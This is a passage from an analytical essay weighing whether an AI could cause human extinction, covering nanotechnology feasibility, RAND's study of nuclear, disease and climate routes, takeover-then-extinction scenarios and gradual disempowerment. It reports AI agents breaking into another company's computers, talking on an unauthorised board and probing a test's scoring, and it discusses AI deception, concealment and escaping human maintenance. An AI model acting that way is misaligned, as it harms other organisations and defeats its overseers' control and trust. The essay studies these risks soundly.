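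Another page on the site, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, comes close to the argument's conclusion. It suggests that governments could require laboratories to check that the DNA they make isn't dangerous, and that a great effort could make the internet much more secure. Yudkowsky and Soares say such measures could make the world "a little more secure" against a rogue superintelligence, but they think survival requires much larger changes.

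### Nanotechnology as a test of the first premise

titotal, a computational physicist who works on simulations at the nanoscale, investigated Yudkowsky's example in September 2023. Looking at the version with the most research behind it, which would build structures out of diamond-like materials by moving atoms into place mechanically, titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, estimated that the technology was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all. He joked that it looked about 20 years away from being "20 years away".

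The idea of building things molecule by molecule goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler, who wrote a thesis on it in 1991. In the early 2000s, a group of researchers set out to build a "nanofactory" that could make many things, including copies of itself. They hoped to finish the first three of their four stages by 2023 and have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all the publications the group listed were theoretical or computational.

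One of these papers simulated a tool meant to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale, a tool has to form a chemical bond with an atom to hold it and break that bond to release it, and the carbon tended to come away with the tool. The better of the two designs failed four times out of five. A later paper claimed that this design would work every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The simulations also suggested that the tools would stick to each other if they touched.

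The one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, never got far enough to try placing atoms on diamond. Moriarty told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond, got only a few poor images of its surface, and then switched to silicon. Without good images, they couldn't have checked whether the atoms had ended up in the right place. When titotal asked him about Yudkowsky's scenario, he said it was a very long way off.

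Other objections apply whatever the machines are made of. *Grey Goo Is Unlikely* argues that making atoms react in exactly the desired way takes a large, complicated molecule that holds them in position and speeds up the reaction, which is roughly what an enzyme does. A reader of Astral Codex Ten made the related argument that machines that copy themselves in the wild would have to use common materials and get their energy from chemistry, so they would have much the same materials and chemistry to work with as bacteria.

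If these objections are right, the most practical nanotechnology might look a lot like biology. It would then be less clearly distinct from engineered disease as a route to extinction, and some defences might work against both. However, titotal himself was more than 95% confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria and viruses is possible, though he didn't know how much more impressive.

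Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that the investigation had missed the main question, which was whether a million superintelligences could build nanofactories in a few years. He agreed that ordinary human science probably wouldn't produce them in our lifetimes. He guessed there was about a 50% chance of something like a very powerful nanofactory, but only a 5% chance that it would be made of diamond-like material. He said he had made up his 50% and suspected that titotal's numbers were no better. titotal still thought that a million cooperating superintelligences would fail to build one in a few years, and he doubted that so many would exist and cooperate.

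Kokotajlo is right that 60 years is the wrong number for a superintelligence. That estimate assumes the pace of human research in 2023, and titotal's main analysis of AI speedups covers only the next decade or so and assumes no intelligence explosion. But anyone who claims that AI would make the research thousands of times faster needs a reason, and the history of the field is not encouraging. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

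On LessWrong, another discussion site, a critic said that the evidence in titotal's post had almost nothing to do with the real disagreement. In reply, titotal said that he had examined one method Yudkowsky had proposed and had never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole.

This seems fair, and problems with one method don't rule out others. But they do matter for the first premise, because its supporters usually give nanotechnology as their example and thought it was unusually well supported. If even nanotechnology turns out to be decades of experiments away, we should be somewhat less confident that a method nobody can describe would be ready in time. It is very plausible that there are weapons humans have never thought of, but the argument also requires the AI to find one, build it and use it before anyone stops it.

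### What thinking alone can't provide

The conclusion follows only if the second premise means that humanity is vulnerable to extinction in many ways. The premise is true in the much weaker sense that many things could do us enormous harm. Power grids, food supplies and computer networks can all fail, and Manheim mentions disinformation and the general fragility of our systems, but most of these failures would leave plenty of survivors. RAND's results on known means suggest that killing everyone is very hard.

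Manheim answers that unlimited resources would make up for this, so his second premise depends heavily on his third. An attack that left a million survivors might still lead to extinction if the AI had the machines to find them and years to do it. Without those machines, the attack would be a catastrophe but would not cause extinction.

The usual objection to the third premise is that intelligence can't replace experiments, factories and time. titotal points out that an AI learning Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, while a good simulation in quantum chemistry can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. In a laboratory, someone has to order parts, prepare samples and find out what went wrong last time. If a secretive AI relies on people to do this, it works at human speed. An automated laboratory would avoid that, but people would have to build it first, which titotal thinks would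 probably take more than a few years.

Kokotajlo thought an automated laboratory might take less than a year, or at most a few years, if a million superintelligences had an obedient nation working for them. He didn't assume the project would be secret. titotal replied that some of the nation's people would tip off everyone else. A more basic problem is that an AI commanding an obedient nation has already won much of the struggle, so its ability to develop nanotechnology from there does little to explain how it would get into that position.

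The strongest evidence that thinking can reduce the need for experiments may be AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could solve that problem without computers the size of planets, and says he heard the question less after AlphaFold 2 showed that it took far less computing power. But the program made better use of past experiments rather than doing without them, since it learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades working out.

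Yudkowsky himself says that running a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be too expensive. He concludes that an AI could succeed only by applying what it had learned from quite different problems. This may well be possible, since human engineers do it all the time, but they usually build prototypes because their first designs rarely work. A superintelligence should need fewer prototypes. Nobody knows whether it would need ten or ten thousand, and the number matters because each test takes time and gives people another chance to notice.

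The website for the book compares a sudden leap in AI with the morning in August 1945 when the world learned about the atomic bomb. The bomb is a good example of a weapon that most people had never imagined, but building it took the Manhattan Project several years, enormous factories and more than 100,000 workers, even though the project's leaders included some of the best physicists alive. The same Astral Codex Ten reader made the point that intelligence also needs physical resources by noting that a human needs fire, a forge and iron to kill a tiger.

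These limits matter less if the AI has plenty of time and nobody suspects it. It could earn money, hire people who didn't know what they were working on, or wait while humans built robots for their own reasons. Sable does all three. The limits matter more if people discover early that the AI is hostile, or if it has to act quickly because a rival will soon appear. So whether the third premise holds depends on a superintelligence's circumstances as well as its intelligence.

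You need to be nearly certain of the argument's premises to conclude that closing a route is nearly worthless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance the argument is right about a particular hostile AI, in which case the AI will kill everyone whatever we do about disease. In the other 40% of cases, disease is its only workable route and succeeds half the time. The total risk is 80%, and closing the disease route lowers it to 60%. Someone could therefore think the argument more likely right than wrong and still expect a large benefit from defences against disease.

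### Whether anyone could test the argument

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence. The three have a stake in the matter because they run an AI company whose work, according to its critics, will destroy the world. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what future superintelligences will do and nothing about earlier systems, though they don't demand a real hostile superintelligence as proof.

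Their main target is the claim that AIs trained by current methods will have alien goals, but the same complaint applies, perhaps with more force, to the claim that an AI would find some way to kill us. If researchers show that one method wouldn't work, a supporter can always say that the AI would use another. Kokotajlo did something like this when he remarked that if nanotechnology took ten years or longer, superintelligences would probably have better ways of taking over. He may be right. But if no result of the investigation could count against the conclusion, the investigation can't support it either.

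Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* makes a milder version of the complaint. It reports finding less writing than expected on which specific scenarios lead to catastrophe. That writing often pointed to nanotechnology, self-improvement or superhuman manipulation without much detail.

The reply is that asking for the AI's plan means asking us to predict something cleverer than we are, and if we could do that reliably, it wouldn't be cleverer. MIRI's 2023 post quotes Jack Rabuck, who heard an interviewer press Yudkowsky for specific predictions. Rabuck's explanation was that Yudkowsky thinks most paths lead to the same end, and that being able to work out the end doesn't mean knowing which path we will take.

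Even if the critics were right about everything else, our inability to specify a superintelligence's plan would not be evidence that we are safe. A medieval army could not have described a machine gun before facing one, and it would have been defeated anyway. But this argument explains only why we shouldn't expect to know the plan, and it gives us no reason to think that a workable one exists.

We can say something about what any plan would need without knowing the plan. We know that Stockfish can't win with a lone king, even if we can't foresee its moves. Similarly, chemists and engineers can estimate how much energy, material and testing a class of weapons would take. *Resources for Chapter 6*, another page on the book's website, lists the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics among those the book answers. Both sides accept that there are limits, but they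 disagree about whether those limits would allow a superintelligence to kill everyone quickly.

Yudkowsky also replies that uncertainty shouldn't make us optimistic. You don't have a 50% chance of winning the lottery just because you will either win or lose. He compares survival to landing a rocket on the Moon, where someone who doesn't understand rockets should expect to miss. In an exchange that MIRI's post reproduces, Aryeh Englander objected that other people have quite different models of the situation, many less alarming, and that near-certainty of doom requires near-certainty that those models are wrong. Yudkowsky answered that a crowd of optimists with different theories can't make a badly designed machine fly.

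But the lottery argument can also apply to the AI's own plan. Leaving no survivors is a narrow target, and an untested plan for hitting it could fail in many ways. Yudkowsky's view is more convincing if extinction is a side effect of an AI remaking the planet, because then the AI doesn't have to aim at anything so precise. MIRI also concedes in its post that having many paths to disaster doesn't by itself make disaster likely. NASA's rocket launches usually succeed, for example, even though they could fail in many ways.

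Other writers have tried to give the argument firmer support. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs thirteen ways that a superintelligence could go wrong with historical cases where a similar pattern caused serious harm. These cases help answer the charge that the argument is pure fantasy, but serious harm is far less than extinction. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer and the way it would make dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not an AI goes rogue. People can at least study how much easier AI makes it to develop particular technologies.

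The premises are easier to test than the conclusion. The first and third would become more plausible if AIs started to get new materials or machines working with far fewer experiments than human teams need, and less plausible if better AIs kept having to wait for the same slow laboratory work. Barnett and colleagues point out that there is a large range between an AI with no power and one that could take over the world, so there should be time to collect this evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones.

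Researchers could test a small version of the fourth step in a simulated contest. The defenders would write down every route they could think of, then an AI would attack, and the researchers would record how often it won by a route that wasn't on the list. The defenders could then close the route the AI used most and run the contest again. If the AI won almost as often, that would support Manheim's claim that patching one route is irrelevant, and if it mostly lost, that would count against the claim. A simulation can't reproduce the whole world, and the AI might win by exploiting a flaw that exists only in the simulation. Still, a series of such contests with increasingly strong AIs would be better evidence than Stockfish's record at chess.

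## Whether known means could kill every human being

Scientists know a good deal about existing dangers, though nobody can calculate the effects of a weapon that doesn't exist. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, three researchers at the policy institute RAND, used that knowledge to examine whether an AI could kill every human being. They published their results in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, and Michael Vermeer described the work for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

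They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered for any tool an AI might use. They then tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

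The team was interested only in human extinction, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society didn't count. Vermeer thinks even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so a scenario that left that many alive didn't qualify. A smaller group might be unable to have descendants, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a population that can no longer reproduce isn't extinct yet. Concluding that it will die out requires further assumptions about biology and technology.

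The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easier to defend than it looks, because even a scenario with a one-in-three chance of killing everyone wouldn't be conclusive. If the hypothesis survived, we would learn only that nobody had proved the danger, not that the danger is small.

Still, the team was right to treat extinction as a separate question, because people live in very different places and circumstances, and some of them could adapt to almost anything. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a case for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Evidence that an AI excels at an intellectual task or could cause a terrible disaster doesn't explain this.

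### Nuclear war

Nine countries together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so there is one warhead for roughly every 700,000 people, many of whom live far from any city.

Vermeer's team expected survivors even if an AI launched every nuclear warhead. People are too spread out for the explosions to reach them all. Ash in the atmosphere would block sunlight and ruin harvests, but even an attack that burned as much as possible would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There also aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland with radiation.

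The comparison with the meteor isn't quite proof, because a smaller shock could still be too much for a species that depends on farming. But people can store food, move and plan, which gives them advantages that the dinosaurs lacked. Humanity would die out only if those advantages failed everywhere.

The report considers three ways that AI could lead to nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain control of the weapons without permission. According to *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a critical reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, the report treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks. The researchers concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, not that AI is unlikely to start one.

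This conclusion also depends on the weapons countries have now. In a panel discussion reported by The Debrief, the researcher Dr. Geist said that today's arsenals probably couldn't cause extinction, but that a country could apparently build one that plausibly would "if it really wanted to". The constraints the RAND team described would therefore apply to an AI limited to existing warheads, but not to one that could get a state to build many more or could run the factories itself.

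### Disease and the last few thousand people

Disease did better on RAND's test. Vermeer reports that the team thought an engineered disease could probably be made almost 100% lethal, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. But "almost" leaves a lot of people alive when the population is this large:

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors out of 8.3 billion |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | 83 million |
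| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 |
| 99.99995% | about 4,000 |

To reduce humanity to a few thousand people, a disease would have to leave only one survivor in every two million. At that rate, a city of ten million would have five survivors.

The share killed also depends on more than how lethal the disease is. Let N be the world's population, r the share of people who catch the disease, and f the share of those infected who die. Then:

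survivors = N × (1 − r × f)

If a disease infects 99.99% of people and kills 99.99% of those it infects, about 1.7 million people survive. Making it lethal to everyone who catches it only halves that number, because 830,000 people never caught it. To cause extinction, an attacker would still have to reach them.

The location of survivors matters as well as their number. If one person in 10,000 survived at random, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor, who would have lost nearly everyone they knew and most of the services they relied on. An island that cut itself off in time would still have its families, boats and skills. A few thousand people in such places might have better prospects than many more survivors scattered across cities.

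Vermeer calls isolated communities the key limitation on a pandemic's ability to cause extinction, since some communities would inevitably isolate themselves once they realised that it threatened the species. An AI would have to infect them despite their isolation or kill them in some other way, so it would need to stay active long after the outbreak began.

The full report is more cautious about disease than Vermeer's article is. In a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers say they couldn't determine whether the disease scenario was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out. The L.A. Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) says the team thought extinction threats probably should be ruled out, which is hard to reconcile with that passage.

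The report also gives reasons to think that the survivor numbers understate the risk of extinction. A small population is more vulnerable to later disasters, so it could die out even if it were large enough to rebuild. An attacker could also combine methods. The researchers note that a disease might not have to be as lethal if the attacker could also use nuclear weapons on the survivors. However, survivors might build up resistance to the disease, and the attacker would have to succeed at each further attack.

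### Heating the planet

Ordinary climate change fell well short of RAND's standard. Even if an AI sped it up, people would look for new places to live, at the poles if necessary. Vermeer says that making the whole Earth uninhabitable would take something much more potent than carbon dioxide.

Some greenhouse gases are much more potent than carbon dioxide. Factories can mass-produce them, and they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth for humans to live.

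The plastics industry in this comparison is one of the world's largest, so an AI would need to run chemical production on something like that scale and hide its intentions, its actions and their effects. The effects may be the hardest to hide, because scientists around the world measure what is in the air and people would notice the heat. Governments could shut down the factories if people found the source early, but the gases already released would go on warming the planet for centuries. The danger therefore depends largely on how much an AI could release before anyone understood what was happening and stopped it.

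The report says this heating scenario "does present a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The falsification is only potential because the hypothesis was about AI, and the researchers say it is unclear how AI would help cause the heating. A hostile government with a large enough chemical industry might cause it without AI.

The researchers were more definite that extreme heating could kill everyone than that disease could. They had set out to show that no extinction scenario existed, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate. If they are right about the physics, an attacker with enough industry and time would not need disease to cause extinction.

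An attacker might still prefer another method to heating, because cost, speed and the chance of getting caught also matter, and an enormous secret chemical industry would do badly on at least two of these. Someone who accepts RAND's result could still think that disease is by far the more serious danger from an AI with few resources, but could no longer say that there is no alternative within known science.

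### Four things an AI would need

The team also found four requirements that any AI would have to meet to cause extinction by these routes:

- It would need the aim of causing human extinction.
- It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as the means of launching nuclear weapons or the plants that make chemicals.
- It would need to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
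- It would need to keep running without humans to maintain it.

Vermeer says that an AI lacking any one of these preconditions would fail. So although it could use any one of several means to kill everyone, denying it a single precondition would block every route that RAND studied.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI aims to cause human extinction, and a 50% chance that it meets each of three further preconditions if it has met the earlier ones. The chance that it meets all four is 6.25%. Suppose also that such an AI has a 40% chance of succeeding with disease, 20% with heating and 2% with nuclear weapons, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one route works is about 53%, so the total risk is about 3.3%.

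A perfect defence against disease would lower that figure to just under 1.4%. Cutting the chance that the AI can run without people, from 50% to 20%, would instead lower it to about 1.3%. Removing that ability altogether would lower it to zero.

However, the preconditions are probably correlated, so multiplying separate estimates of the four would be an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. An AI able to deceive people for years would probably also be better than average at taking over machines, and an AI with many capable robots would need less human help.

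The preconditions may also be less universal than Vermeer suggests. He says an AI must outlast its human maintainers because it would have to take further action as society collapsed. This makes sense for disease, where the AI would have to deal with isolated communities, but less sense for gases that stay in the air for centuries, since the planet would keep heating up after the AI had stopped working. The Sociable's summary of the report's minimum requirements for the heating route lists large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the aim of extinction, but not survival without people.

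An AI with its own goals would still have reason to preserve itself, but one that somebody built or instructed only to kill everyone might have no plans for afterwards. With such an AI, making computers depend on human maintenance would protect people less against the heating route than against disease.

There may also be several ways to meet each precondition. An AI could gain control of a factory by breaking into its computers, buying it, persuading its managers or getting the job of running it. Blocking this precondition means preventing all of these. That is probably still easier than defending against every possible weapon, because the same security measures protect a factory whatever it makes.

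### How far the AI of 2026 meets them

In September 2026, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic set off a public argument about human extinction. Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Vermeer, quoted in the L.A. Times, called such forecasts "prophecies" because they rest on untestable assumptions about the events leading to extinction.

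Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* compares these forecasts with Elon Musk's claims about putting people on Mars. Anyone who doubts Musk's claims can ask whether his company has a working vehicle or a lander. People can similarly check whether current AI systems have the abilities in RAND's preconditions, though this can't show whether 10% is the right number.

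In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, an AI company. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says that 700 agents did it to solve a problem. In August, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from each other. METR thought the attack mainly aimed to find out how a test's scoring system worked.

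The incident shows that agents can cause harm in the course of a task without anyone asking them to, which many people used to regard as speculation. But this is a long way from wanting humanity dead, and the incident provides no direct evidence that an AI would come to want that.

A person could also give an AI that aim. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists humans weaponising extremely powerful AI as one of two broad paths that worry experts. Vermeer also thinks developers might accidentally create an AI with all four abilities.

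A commentary in the L.A. Times argues that AI systems blamed for going rogue are still under human control, and that their handlers encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention. That is a fair point about responsibility, but if hundreds of agents can break into another company before their developer stops them, the developer's control over them has at least one serious gap.

The incident is also some indirect evidence about the second precondition, control of physical systems, because the agents broke into computers and many machines run on computers. In another RAND paper, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) count autonomous cars, drones, and household and business machines as robots, so by their definition millions of robots are already in use. They warn that an attacker might one day take over huge numbers of them through a single shared flaw.

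For now, most of these robots have narrow uses. A delivery drone can't repair a power station, and a self-driving car can't load its own cargo. Vermeer and his co-authors think it is plausible that someone could soon build a generally capable robot run by AGI, but they say many problems remain. The worst attacks they describe are mass-casualty attacks and war against the United States, which would leave most of the world's population alive.

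They also note that if robots take over infrastructure maintenance, there may be too few trained people to restore it after an attack. Automation could therefore help an AI survive without humans and also make humans more dependent on it for survival.

RAND has written a planning exercise in which AI controls robots, drones, and the systems that run water and power supplies. The exercise is not evidence that any present AI could do this. Running a country's power grid would be much harder than hacking into one company, and keeping control of the grid while its owners tried to take it back would be harder still.

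Obtaining human help looks easier. Companies have begun using AI agents to contact suppliers and negotiate contracts, according to the L.A. Times, though these agents still make mistakes. An AI with money might not need to be unusually persuasive, since people do all sorts of work for employers they have never met. The Existential Risk Observatory similarly asks why RAND expected an AI to need capable robots for a biological attack if it could hire or convince people.

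Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that many people already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run. He finds it easy to imagine a smarter, more strategic system tricking someone into doing harmful work. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, stressed how much can go wrong in making complicated physical things. He thinks failure is more likely, because otherwise designing drugs would be easy. Both may be right, since an AI could recruit helpers who then couldn't do the work.

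Concealment would be harder for an AI than recruitment. According to OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face incident, the attack took place on 11–13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The agents' role therefore stayed unknown for about nine days, which is alarming because OpenAI was running them itself. But an AI secretly building a chemical industry would have to stay hidden for much longer, while deceiving suppliers, inspectors and other companies, any of whom might report it.

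We shouldn't take too much comfort from this, because the agents may not have been trying to stay hidden, and we only know about the incidents that someone discovered. Vermeer himself notes that developers have observed AI that can scheme and deceive. But the evidence from July is much stronger for short-term evasion than for a plan lasting years.

An AI's survival without human maintenance seems the furthest off. Computers need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, all of which depend on industries that people operate. In the RAND report's disease scenario, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. An AI could store fuel and spare parts, but it would eventually need to make more. To last indefinitely, it would need robots to run mines, power stations and chip factories, and robots to repair those robots.

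No system in 2026 comes close to this, but it is much less certain that none will in ten or twenty years. Companies are developing humanoid robots because they expect labor shortages, and Vermeer and colleagues cite a forecast that wide deployment within a decade looks increasingly feasible. A hostile AI might therefore only have to wait, like Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, while people built an automated economy for commercial reasons.

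For the same reason, people still have time to influence this precondition. The paper recommends designing robots for safety from the start, favouring specialised machines over general ones, requiring a set level of security and banning especially dangerous combinations of abilities. It acknowledges that most, if not all, of the broader restrictions would have an economic cost. A country that limited its own robots could also lose business to one that didn't, so the measures would be hard to sustain if only a few governments adopted them.

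### Means that RAND didn't study

The most obvious objection to the RAND study is that it leaves out other technologies. The Existential Risk Observatory says RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. It also argues that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later by any means it liked.

The objection is logically correct, because examining three scenarios can't establish the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario of a certain kind. Starting with the best-known dangers was sensible, but it tells us little about weapons nobody has thought of. A scholarly review, *Extinction of the human species*, likewise says that extinction can't be ruled out, and counts emerging technologies among the new threats people have created.

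A commenter on the Observatory's reply thought that critics should do more than point out the gap. Even a rogue AI would have only a limited set of tools, the commenter argued, so critics should take the obvious first step and describe a strategy that RAND had missed.

RAND's preconditions may be more reliable than its list of routes. A hostile AI would have to affect the physical world whatever weapon it used, and it would need power and repairs if it wanted to keep operating afterwards.

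Of the preconditions, the aim of causing extinction is the one that other routes are most likely not to require. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios his team studied could happen by accident. But an AI wouldn't need that aim if people died as a side effect of it remaking the planet, as Yudkowsky and Soares think they might. It would need enough industry to change the whole Earth, so its ability to control physical systems and survive without humans would matter more. We also couldn't rely on detecting hostile intent before the danger became serious.

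## Taking control first and causing extinction later

RAND's researchers looked for a way that an AI could kill every last person while people were still able to hide, plan and fight back. An AI that had already taken control would have an easier job, because it could use slower and cruder means without anyone stopping it. The Existential Risk Observatory relied heavily on this point in its 2025 reply to RAND. The argument has three steps:

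1. An AI could take control by killing far fewer people than it would have to kill to cause extinction.
2. Once it had control, nobody could stop it, so it would have as much time and as many attempts as it wanted.
3. So an AI that wanted everyone dead wouldn't need a weapon that could kill everyone.

If an AI in control shrank the population by only 5% a year, the last of 8.3 billion people would die after about 450 years.

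Control would also help the AI meet RAND's preconditions, since it could make people build the robots that would replace them.

The second step is nearly true by definition, although the loss of control might be temporary, since people have overthrown many rulers who seemed secure. It is less clear whether an AI could take control so easily, and whether it would then kill everyone.

### The surrender of the Netherlands

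The Observatory gives the example of Rotterdam, which German bombers attacked on 14 May 1940. The raid killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the Dutch army surrendered within a day. The Observatory concludes that conquerors seldom need to kill the people they want to rule, because a sufficient show of strength makes them give up.

The raid came at the end of a five-day invasion in which thousands of other Dutch people died, so 0.01% understates the death toll, although the full share is still below 0.1%. A more serious problem with the comparison is that the German army was already winning on the ground, and the Dutch could see that it was able to occupy the country. An AI without soldiers or robots might carry out an equally deadly attack but have no way to occupy the country afterward.

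Most of the Dutch population survived the occupation. The Germans wanted the country's workers, farms and factories, and relied on Dutch officials to run it. They also murdered about 100,000 Jews, roughly three-quarters of those living there. The occupation therefore supports the claim that killing becomes much easier after a surrender, but the Germans had reasons to keep most of the population alive that an AI with enough robots would lack.

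The Dutch could also expect most of their people to live if they stopped fighting. People who believed an AI meant to exterminate them might go on fighting even after losing half the population, so the AI would have to hide its intentions or make promises that people believed. The Observatory thinks an AI might manipulate the media so well that people wouldn't resist at all.

One commenter objected that the Observatory had changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied only techniques that could cause extinction. That seems right as a defence of RAND's report, but any estimate of how likely AI is to cause extinction has to include slow extinction after a takeover.

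### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who writes about AI risk, argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat all of humanity without being any smarter than people. He meant that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so defeat would not necessarily mean extinction.

His argument starts from the fact that developing an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Using a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra, he supposed that the first AI able to do nearly any job a person can do from a computer would arrive around 2036. The computers that had trained it could then run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run each copy more cheaply, so their numbers might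 soon reach billions.

This version of the argument doesn't depend on weapons humans haven't thought of, so doubts about nanotechnology don't affect it. But it assumes that the AIs are hostile and cooperate with each other. Karnofsky accepted both assumptions for the sake of argument and left defending them for later essays.

Karnofsky thought a large population of AIs would find somewhere people could not switch off their computers, perhaps with the help of human allies they had bribed, threatened or persuaded. He also expected some warning signs, but pointed out that civil wars have them too, and that people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

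Another reply is that many companies and governments would have their own AIs, which would keep each other in check. This works only if the AIs stay loyal to their different owners. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that AIs can cooperate without authorisation but also that a large minority may not take part. Those agents all came from one company, and it is much harder to say whether AIs from rival companies would side with each other against their owners.

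Large numbers also wouldn't directly give AIs control of the physical world. Several hundred million AIs working remotely could outthink an army, but they would need people or machines to stop the army from cutting their power. Karnofsky's argument therefore gets stronger as people put AIs in charge of more robots and weapons, which he expected people to do because it would be profitable.

Karnofsky doesn't assume that defeat by AI would mean extinction. Wiblin and Harris (2023) list the possibility that misaligned AI might not kill us all as a topic of their interview with him, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*.

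### Losing control without a fight

AIs might also end up in control without any of them trying to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

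Governments likewise need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey him. Kulveit and colleagues note that states that rely on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they depend on them less, and they expect AI to have a similar effect everywhere. If AIs did most of the work, paid most of the taxes (through the companies that owned them) and ran the security forces, a government could ignore its people with few consequences.

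This can happen without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision may lose to a rival that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its army may fear a country that has automated its own. Using one institution to fix problems in another can also make things worse. For example, if the state supported everyone whose job had disappeared, people would depend on the state more than it depended on them.

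Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder degree, people stay rich and may even get richer, but have less and less say in what happens. In the more extreme degree, people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy is booming by the usual measures. The second is much closer to extinction, and someone could expect the first without expecting the second.

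Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He notes that all the feedback in them makes matters worse, whereas people have often resisted new technologies or changed how others used them. People also react to what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major conflict before the AI arrives.

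Jedlička's criticism is a strong objection to the idea that everything would go smoothly until people had no power left. But strikes, boycotts and uprisings work only while someone still needs the people taking part. Resistance would therefore have to come fairly early, when many people might still be getting richer and the danger would be easy to dismiss. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. A serious conflict over AI could itself be very destructive, so the criticism makes the gradual scenario less likely without making the future clearly safer.

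### Extinction as a side effect

AIs could cause human extinction unintentionally by using what people need to survive, just as people drained marshes for farmland without trying to exterminate the birds that lived there. Kulveit and colleagues describe AIs outbidding humans for land, energy and raw materials. Food might become too expensive for most people, and companies might stop maintaining supply chains that were no longer profitable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this risk as unintentional and describes how widespread use of AI could lead to job losses that leave people unable to afford basic necessities.

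Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful regimes in the past were limited by their reliance on humans, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An economy that ran without humans could keep growing even after people began to starve.

Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch's estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to human extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a mixture of these. He thinks 40 of those 50 percentage points fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. These dates look very early, because his estimate requires industries that can sustain themselves entirely without humans, which is far beyond anything that exists in 2026. He could still be right about the mechanism even if his dates are wrong by decades.

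Defences against disease would do almost nothing to prevent this kind of extinction. Even if they stopped every disease, people could still die because the economy left them without food.

### Whether an AI in control would kill everyone

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to estimate in 2025 what would happen to people if misaligned AIs took over. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that about half of the people alive would die on average, and that the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. His estimate of the extinction risk has three parts:

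| Cause of extinction | Approximate chance after a takeover |
| --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion by the AIs | 15% |
| The takeover itself, including efforts to keep power | 5% |
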